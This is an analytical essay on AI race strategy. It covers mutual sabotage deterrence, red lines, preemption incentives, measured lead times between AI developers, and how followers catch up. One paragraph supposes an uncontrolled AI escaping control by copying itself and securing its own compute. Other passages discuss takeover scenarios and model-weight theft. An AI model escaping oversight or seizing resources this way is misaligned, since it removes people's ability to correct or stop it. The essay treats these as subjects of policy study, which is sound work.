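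Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that MAIM didn't create this problem, but they don't show that the threat of sabotage would solve it in time. MAIM would also require laboratories to be secure enough to keep terrorists out yet open enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage them, as Barnett and Scher point out.

### Nobody knows where to draw the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. But developers may approach this line gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare this to slicing a salami. If AI does half of a laboratory's research this year and a little more each month, a rival has no obvious reason to attack in any particular month.

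Abecassis adds that developers can't easily stay on the permitted side of such a line. Training a model to program well will probably also make it better at AI research. They can't predict exactly how good it will be, and they may make it considerably more capable after the main training run.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. States could also clarify their limits through regular talks, or use a mild act of sabotage as a warning.

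The power grid is an easier case, though, because everyone notices a blackout, while a rival might not know that a laboratory had automated its research. Abecassis would therefore put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily and would have longer to react. But countries would have to give up some useful AI as well as superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines if inspections make them enforceable, so part of the remaining disagreement is about how much ordinary progress to give up.

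### A setback may be too short

Abecassis distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but sabotage may only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice tampering early enough to lose little work, and even Stuxnet left most of Iran's centrifuges intact. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

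In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi also doubts that a few months' delay would achieve much. He expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat has to stop its AI programme. If it carries on and its rivals attack, it loses the same programme, so it might as well carry on.

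Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that ignores the threat has to spend money on defence that it could have spent on research. It also shows everyone how determined it is, which makes harsher measures easier to justify. The threat might still discourage it from using the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research. This reply is reasonable, but the "harsher measures" amount to punishment, which Abecassis considers much more likely to escalate out of control.

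How much a short setback matters depends on what the attacker wants. If each attack delays the leader by three months, a follower that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether has to succeed every three months for as long as the project lasts. Barnett and Scher question whether anyone could keep this up, because the victim learns from each attack what to fix. But a follower that is six months behind and only wants to prevent a monopoly needs to delay the leader by six months in total. Two successful attacks might be enough, provided the leader didn't slow the follower in return.

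### An attack could start a war

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of retaliation might deter saboteurs. In 2018, the American government declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risks of an American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. People also see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, so an attacker would find it hard to justify the strike.

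The nuclear record also makes threats of sabotage less believable. Zvi points out that North Korea built its bombs because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He argues that MAIM works only if governments all believe that superintelligence is near and that their rivals would attack. A government that doubts this may carry on with its AI project until it is too late for either side to back down.

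Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They also think a clear ladder of responses would make a sudden war less likely, because a state could show its alarm through mild measures first. Intelligence services already spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, so governments could take the first steps before they were convinced about superintelligence.

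This last point is persuasive about espionage and covert sabotage, but less so about open attacks on a nuclear power. It also fits badly with their argument about the power grid. If a vague nuclear threat has protected American power stations from cyberattack, the same threat might protect American data centres, in which case MAIM would do little to restrain the United States.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could choose this course deliberately, by promising massive retaliation, strengthening its defences and hiding its progress. In a reply, one defender of MAIM considered this plausible but destabilising. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues proposed in 2022 that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could instead allow rival AI powers to coexist fairly peacefully. That would make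 sense between equals, but when only the leader is about to get superintelligence, protecting every project from attack mainly benefits the leader.

### The leader may get through before anyone acts

If a takeoff lasts only days, a rival may have no time to respond. Abecassis points out that waiting until research is fully automated leaves almost no margin for error, because that is about the last moment when anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. If it turned out to be shorter, states could choose an earlier red line.

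Even a takeoff of several months could be too fast for a slow government. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine automation making AI research ten times faster, so that a decade of progress takes a year. If a rival needed six weeks to notice and agree on a response, the leader would meanwhile make more than a year of progress at the old speed. The rival would need to prepare its attack before any crisis, perhaps by placing malicious software in the leader's data centres. If the leader discovered the software, it might conclude that an attack was imminent.

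### The most dangerous time for a leader that wants a monopoly

Such a leader is safe only when it can withstand every step of escalation, including an attack on its cities. It is still vulnerable on the day it reaches superintelligence, because its data centres haven't moved and its rivals still have their missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority that AI might provide. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals' conventional forces or destroy their infrastructure through cyberattacks, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too, perhaps by finding its rivals' submarines and mobile missiles and building effective missile defences. Better cyberdefences might come within days of superintelligence because they are mostly software. Missile defences would probably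 take much longer because they require manufacturing interceptors and sensors.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that shows how much this matters. In a nuclear standoff, an attack is worthwhile only if its value is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the attack destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost. Suppose D is 100 and I is small enough to ignore. If π is 10 per cent, the attack has to be worth at least 900; if π is 90 per cent, only about 11. A superintelligence that was good at finding submarines could therefore raise π enough to make a reckless attack attractive, and the leader's rivals would know this.

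The danger of an attack should be greatest shortly before the leader becomes safe from one, when its rivals have the most reason to act. Suppose that the leader reaches superintelligence on 1 January and will be safe from attack on 1 April. The previous October, its rivals can still hope that the project will fail, and they can wait for better information. By March they may know that it has succeeded, and they have only weeks left in which an attack could work.

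But the rivals won't know the date is 1 April. If they think it might be 1 February, they have to decide in January, with weaker evidence. The leader knows the rivals are running out of time, so it may strike their missiles or cyberattack units first. Arnold describes this as a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

Many of the ways a leader could protect itself would make this period more dangerous. If it moved its chips underground, everyone would see that it was preparing for an attack. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM thought that a state might threaten to sabotage a rival simply for building a large underground data centre. Secrecy could also provoke an attack, for the reasons Debs and Monteiro give.

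The risk of retaliation also affects when the leader should sabotage a follower's project. An attack in January would give a rival that is still dangerous another reason to retaliate. The leader would do better to wait until April, which still leaves three months before the follower's superintelligence arrives on 1 July. But if the leader needs nine months to make itself safe, the follower will catch up first, so the leader has to either attack while it is vulnerable or accept that its monopoly will end.

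This reasoning changes if the leader is an AI system acting for itself. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that an uncontrolled AI may not respond to threats as a government would, and that even military force may stop working once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power. Until then, destroying its hardware might still stop it, even if threats did not. Rivals would therefore have even more reason to act early, although they might not know that the AI had escaped control.

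### How mutual sabotage could end

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, doubts that anyone could limit such a conflict. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) sees four ways for a race to end: an agreement or an outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time.

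He thinks the first developer to build superintelligence must also stop its rivals from building it, or they will soon have it too. Rivals can see this coming and will try to steal or destroy the leader's system. The attacks might begin with sabotage of a training run or a raid on a chip factory. But he argues that they can stop only when all parties have lost the capacity either to race or to attack. Each side believes its survival is at stake, so either outcome probably means a catastrophic war.

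The tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes suggest that both sides might instead put up with a steady level of sabotage for some time. That might be tolerable while superintelligence is years away, but it would be harder to sustain in the last few months, when one successful training run could decide the outcome. A leader with superintelligence might also be able to disarm its rivals without a large war. Aguirre doubts that anyone could gain such an advantage peacefully, and a leader couldn't test the plan beforehand.

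The one way out Aguirre sees is for the racers to realise that nobody can win. He believes this happened near the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood that nuclear winter would ruin an attacker even if its victim never fired back.

### When self-interest favours stopping

Aguirre also co-wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that applies game theory to this idea and has not yet been peer-reviewed. It models when two states would pause the development of superintelligence purely out of self-interest. In the model, one state leads, and each decides once whether to race or pause.

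A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and a state that wins after pausing has none. The researchers base the 15 per cent on surveys of experts, though it is partly a judgement. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence eventually, but safely.

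Racing against a state that pauses improves the racer's odds. In the researchers' low-uncertainty case, an even chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance rises to 33 per cent. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, s the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With B = (1 − s)/σ, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

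C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

It prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Both thresholds rise with L, so the state that is more likely to lose has to fear catastrophe more strongly before it will pause. The table below shows the results of these formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 unless noted otherwise.

| Situation | A mutual pause can hold if C is at least | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome if C is at least |
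|---|---|---|
| Even race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Even race, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Even race, smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning | 3.7 | 3.7 |

C is how bad a government thinks the step from defeat to catastrophe is, divided by how bad it thinks the step from victory to defeat is. In an even race, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, but would race if it didn't. Even a C of 1.6 is demanding, because a government that sees defeat as almost the end of the world will have a much lower C, and will race.

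A leader that is far ahead doesn't need to trust the follower in order to pause. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, it prefers to pause once C is about 1, even if the follower races. The follower has little to lose and keeps racing until C reaches 3.7. Between these values, the leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would raise C. They cite warnings from leading researchers, opinion polls, the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But the American government has since rescinded the order, as Aguirre notes in his essay, so the trend is less steady than it appears from this list.

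The model also leaves out sabotage. In the model, a leader facing a reckless follower can only race or accept the follower's 33 per cent chance of winning. In reality, the leader could also attack the follower's project and then continue at its own careful pace. This option becomes more attractive the more the leader fears an accident, so a leader willing to pause out of fear could also be willing to attack.

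## How long leads in AI last today, and how followers catch up

In most of the examples so far, the leader is six months ahead. A leader that expects its rival to catch up in three weeks has little time to prepare an attack, while a leader that expects to stay ahead for four years may see no need to attack.

The six technology races that Bostrom looked at in 2014 give an early estimate of how long leads last. The last column shows which of the countries he lists came third.

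| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
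| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

(The Soviet Union also tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in 1953.)

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. The six lags in the table average about 26 months, but three lasted four months or less and the other three lasted at least three years. In the short cases, both countries were already building similar rockets when one succeeded. AI is probably closer to those cases, since several companies are now building similar systems with similar chips.

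The third country arrived between 5 and 42 years after the first. If the American government had stopped the Soviet bomb programme in 1948, its monopoly would have lasted about three years longer, until Britain's test. Disabling the nearest follower in AI might gain the leader far less time, because the third developer may be only weeks behind the second.

### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. To measure how long leads last, Epoch AI counted the days between the release of each model that set a new record and the release of the next one that did. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then led between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

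Seven weeks underestimates a developer's lead, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row because o1 took over from o1-mini, which had led for 96 days. OpenAI was ahead again from 16 April 2025, when it released o3, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Four OpenAI models held first place during those seven months. Google then led for only 23 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

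A model can also rank first by a very small margin. GPT-5.2 Pro, the stronger version of that model, scored 154.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but the uncertainty range for each score spans more than ten points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 0.7-point difference equals less than three weeks of progress. If Epoch AI ignored differences this small, several of the leads would last somewhat longer.

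### Open models, Chinese developers and cyber tasks

The gap is larger between the leading American companies and developers further back. Epoch AI compares American models with Chinese ones, and closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with open models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on cyber tasks alone.

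| Follower and leader | Period or models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
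| Open and closed models, cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of them. If the rule instead requires the open model's main score to be higher, the gap is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

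Even the stricter rule gives a shorter time than the lead time defined at the start, which is how long a follower needs to reach what the leader has now. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The first open model to score higher seems to have been Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, about eight and a half months later. Under the stricter rule, the gap on that date was only five months, because the first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025.

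Epoch AI uses a similar method for China and treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month maximum is how long it took for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, in May 2024. No Chinese model passed o3 until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, a little over nine months after o3 came out. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the estimates of the Chinese gap and the open-model gap largely describe the same developers. That the two estimates agree is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

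It isn't clear whether followers are getting closer. AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities shrank, while Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capabilities grew from three months to four. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, used other organisations' data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind, and said this gap had narrowed over two years. Differences of a month or two could easily come from the choice of tests. GPT-4's long time in the lead suggests that leads were longer when fewer companies were competing.

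### How soon rivals completed AISI's network attack

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to completely take over the simulated company network described earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second that same month. Digital Watch reports that AISI therefore thinks the gains are not limited to one family of models. If a leader's advantage had depended on this ability, Anthropic's publicly known lead would have lasted a few weeks at most.

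Moonshot's Kimi K3 managed it in July, about three months after the first success. It had reached the level that drew attention in April, but by July the best closed models were succeeding far more often.

The difference was larger on harder work. The Decoder describes a test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, using 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 was far behind them and failed at the hardest levels, although it did better than GLM-5.2. Estimates of the gap in months can therefore vary a lot with the difficulty of the task.

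### How followers catch up

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a modelling study, notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. It attributes this to imitation, diminishing returns and the spread of knowledge. Diminishing returns help followers because each new improvement is harder for the leader to find, while followers only have to copy the previous one.

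Published research is the easiest thing to copy. A leader can stop publishing, and if it already has superintelligence it may have no reason to tell anyone how it built it. But it can't stop other laboratories from publishing or releasing their own weights. It would also have to hide its success, since knowing that a method works saves a follower from wasting money on some of the alternatives. According to Bostrom, even a follower that sees exactly what the leader is doing may need many months to switch to a better approach, because its staff and equipment suit the old one.

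Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge that never appears in a paper. A leader can limit this by paying people to stay and telling each of them less, but California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that ban people from joining a competitor. A state project could restrict its staff much more tightly.

To distill a leader's model, a follower needs only the model's answers to a large number of questions, not the leader's papers or staff. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. That would make sense if a copied model learns most about the kinds of task in the leader's answers and less about rare, difficult ones. A leader can prevent distillation entirely by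 giving no outsider access to its model, but then it earns nothing from selling access.

If a follower steals the leader's weights, the leader's lead in models drops to zero that day, however long it was before. The follower still needs chips to run the model, and a leader with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies and may soon be ahead again. Guards, isolated computers and a small staff reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it. Bostrom describes how China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing people who revealed the method. Around AD 300, a Japanese expedition obtained silkworm eggs and abducted four girls who knew how to use them.

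### Cheaper algorithms and more compute

A follower can also catch up honestly, by getting the same ability from less compute. DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025, despite American export controls. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored above OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, but a few points below o1, although many people thought it had matched the best American models.

Estimates of the speed of this kind of progress vary widely. At the end of 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI argued that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability might be falling by a factor of 60 each year. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier put the factor at about three. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used for its best model, and never gets more. The follower would need about 25 months to match that model if the requirement falls threefold a year, or less than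 7 months if it falls 60-fold.

Recent releases look closer to the higher estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower, and Epoch AI thinks it used about an eleventh of the training compute. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's compute, and Epoch AI calls its own figure speculative. Part of the compute saving could also come from distillation, which doesn't require a better algorithm. If so, a leader might slow followers a good deal by cutting off access to its models.

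Secrecy can protect only the algorithms that the leader itself discovers, and only until someone else discovers them too. By the early 1970s, cryptographers in a British government agency knew two of the main mathematical methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. They kept the methods secret, but academic researchers discovered them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978, ending the agency's lead of several years.

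The other honest way to catch up is to buy more chips. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 scored about the same as o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Compute helped xAI get close to the leading developers quickly, but it didn't make up for everything OpenAI did better.

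A leader could limit a follower's access to chips by outbidding it or persuading a government to impose export controls, but not by being secretive. It could also invest its income from AI in more chips, use those to build better models, and earn still more. *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulated competition between a leader and a follower under 4,000 sets of assumptions. In 82 of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing, without relying on AI that speeds up AI research. Most of these cases came from reinvestment in hardware. But leaders that won through such accumulation took a median of about 14.5 years, so this process would do little to extend a lead due to end in six months.

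### Could a follower skip the expensive part?

Some argue that catching up could become cheaper once AI does most of the work of building better AI, although many people expect the leader to stay ahead at that point. If a company spends 10 billion dollars on each of three models, and each model does much of the research for the next, a follower that obtains the third can use it to develop a fourth without having paid for the first two. If the follower has as many chips as the leader, it might finish the fourth model at about the same time as the leader does, or even sooner.

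How well this works depends on how the follower obtains the model. A follower that steals it has the whole model and can run it day and night. One that distils it gets a weaker version. One that pays for access can use the original as a researcher, but only as long as the supplier allows it. Most suppliers would refuse if they knew, as OpenAI did with Cursor, but it may be hard to tell whether a customer is using a general model to design a competitor. The customer could divide the work among many accounts or present it as ordinary programming.

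The usual reply is that the leader would keep its best model for its own researchers. It could sell a weaker general model, or a very capable one that works only in a narrow field. It could also sell what the AI produces, such as a drug design, without giving access to the system, or limit how much each customer can use. Automated research probably needs a lot of computing power, so a modest limit could leave a follower with too few artificial researchers to make much difference.

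This reply is convincing for a leader that is far ahead or funded by a government. It is less convincing for a company with a close competitor. If Anthropic kept a new model to itself for six months, OpenAI could sell a similar one to Anthropic's customers and use the money to buy chips. Competition therefore limits how long a narrow lead can stay hidden. Once a leader's second-best model outsells everyone else's best, it can afford to withhold its own best model, and followers have nothing recent to copy unless they steal the withheld one.

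### Why the real lead may be longer

All these measurements compare models that outsiders could test. Epoch AI gives two reasons why it may underestimate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. The leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons.

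A model can have large effects on the world before most competitors can try it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were using Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the record for any month before Mythos.

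A rough correction is to add the time the leader holds its model back and subtract the time the follower does:

Real lead = gap between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If an American company releases a model seven months before a Chinese company releases its equal, and each held its finished model for two months before release, the real lead is seven months. If the American company held its model for six months and the Chinese company for one, the real lead is twelve months. A developer close to superintelligence would have strong reasons to wait longer than usual, so the gap between releases would become a less reliable measure of the real lead when other developers and governments most needed to know it.

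Correcting for release delays can also shorten the lead. If the leader releases a model one month after finishing it, and a follower releases a comparable model seven months later after keeping it secret for four, the actual lead is four months. The leader knows its own delay but has to guess the follower's, so it may plan for more time than it has.

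## Whether a lead would widen during rapid AI progress, and how far sabotage could prolong it

Even if a leader knew exactly how many days ahead it was, it would still have to work out how much of an advantage that gave it. A six-month lead might mean only a slightly better product while progress is slow, but near the end of a fast takeoff it could be the difference between a roughly human-level system and a superintelligence.

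### How a few months become a large gap

Suppose that a single number measures capability and that it doubles every D months. If the follower moves along the same curve L months later, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

2^(L/D)

| Doubling time (D) | Ratio with a four-month lead | Ratio with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1.59 | 2 |
| 2 months | 4 | 8 |
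| 1 month | 16 | 64 |

The follower is just as many months behind in the last row as in the first, but those months now contain more doublings.

Growth can also be faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple curve of this kind is capability = 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date on which the leader's capability would become infinite. If a rival follows the same curve with a lag of L, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is 1 + L/(T − t). With a six-month lead, the ratio is 1.1 when the leader is five years from T, 2 when it is six months away, and 11 when it is about 18 days away.

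Capability can't become infinite, so the curve has to flatten before T. Growth is limited by the supply of electricity and cooling, and by the years it takes to build chip factories. Once the leader hits such a limit, the follower starts to close the gap. Suppose capability doubles every month up to a ceiling, and the leader gets there four months before the follower. The leader is 16 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the ceiling and 8 times as capable a month later, and after four months the two are level. The leader can keep its advantage for longer only by raising its own ceiling, perhaps with more chips, or by holding the follower back.

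It is also unclear whether a ratio of 16 would in practice mean 16 times as many copies of an equally good researcher, or a system that produces ideas the follower's system never would. The second would probably be much more dangerous to the follower.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs currently grows about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training run add roughly another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together, these are equivalent to training compute growing more than 30-fold a year. At 30-fold growth, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about 5.5 times as much training compute. This factor measures inputs, and 5.5 times the compute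 doesn't make a model 5.5 times as useful.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster technological progress once AI can replace human researchers. Global research effort currently grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI total begins to rival the human one, total research effort should grow at roughly the AI rate. They think this would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If progress were ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed.

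That progress would be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. A leader might therefore get far ahead in cyberattack in its six months but make almost no progress in missile defence. Rival governments would also still think at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 happening ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

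### Whether the lead stays the same length

The calculations above keep L fixed, but whether it stays fixed depends on what causes the acceleration. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and the doubling time falls from twelve months to one. If each developer speeds up because of its own AI, the follower speeds up only when it reaches the same stage, four months after the leader. The lead is still four months, and the ratio rises from 1.26 to 16. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because somebody publishes a better research method, the ratio stays at 1.26, which is a lead of ten days at the new pace.

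Daniel Kokotajlo overlooked this difference in his 2019 essay for AI Impacts, which argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He started from Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he believed that the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, a lead of three years should have the same effect, and at 100 times, a lead of about four months. He put the chance that a single project or AI could gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

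Kokotajlo argued that a leading project can pull further ahead even if, as critics usually object, it is unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. It can keep its own discoveries secret while using those that others publish. Suppose the world publishes 90 discoveries a year, the leader makes 10 and keeps them secret, and the runner-up makes 8 and does the same. The leader makes less than a tenth of all discoveries, but after a year it can use 100 of them and the runner-up can use 98. The gap grows every year, and grows faster if knowing more speeds up research.

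He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because spies would still be humans infiltrating human institutions. Britain had tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than one AI project. He also thought a project could live on investors' money for several years without selling its discoveries, as DeepMind was then doing at a cost of about a billion dollars a year to its parent company.

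The runner-up could join forces with the third-placed project. If the leader had 10 secret discoveries, the runner-up 8 and the third project 7, the two partners would have 15 between them. Kokotajlo answered that such coalitions would be hard to form because AI research depends on rare, clever people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition is effectively another project, which might then gain the advantage itself. The first answer looks weaker if progress depends mostly on chips, since partners can pool those by contract. The second supports his claim that some project could dominate, but that project might not be the original leader.

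The essay also contains an arithmetic error. Kokotajlo imagines a lead of six months and compares it to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower finds 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months.

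He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The gap in metres may still grow a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, and if everything on both sides had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted about five months.

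Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thinks a short lead would be decisive if somebody could keep it. He suspects it would be enough for one corporation to do 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

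Rapid growth would also make secrecy more expensive for companies. If AI is making the rest of the economy grow very quickly, investors who can afford to support a secretive company this year may be too poor, relative to everyone else, to do so next year. A government could fund a secret project more easily because it could tax the growing AI industry.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* reports that Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a smaller entity such as a corporation could do it. On this view, better technology has often decided wars between states, and AI is exceptional mainly because it makes change so rapid. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company taking over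 the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, rather than fighting it.

### When an economic lead becomes permanent

Kokotajlo's cars are identical, but a leader may have the faster car if being ahead brings it more money and better AI. Tobias Sytsma of RAND models this possibility in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. His model has a leading economy and a following one, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (X), how widely they use it (Z) and the hardware available to run it (H). All the gaps are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

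dX/dt = aX + bZ

dZ/dt = rX + cZ − k(Z − H)

dH/dt = mY + eH

The term with k applies only when Z is greater than H, meaning the leader's hardware can't support all the AI it wants to use. The first equation then also uses H instead of Z, because a developer learns only from systems that are running. Y is the gap in income, which equals X + Z if investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful.

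The most important number is a. It is negative if the follower copies the leader's AI faster than that AI helps the leader make further improvements. At −0.14, half of the quality gap would disappear in about five years. If a is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower, so the gap grows faster as it widens. At 0.5, the highest value Sytsma uses, a leader whose AI is twice as good as the follower's would have AI four times as good after about 17 months and 16 times as good after 33, even if the other terms added nothing.

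A lead can become permanent when a is negative too. Using AI widely teaches a developer how to improve it (b), and better AI encourages wider use (r). If hardware is plentiful, this loop makes the lead grow when

b × r > a × c

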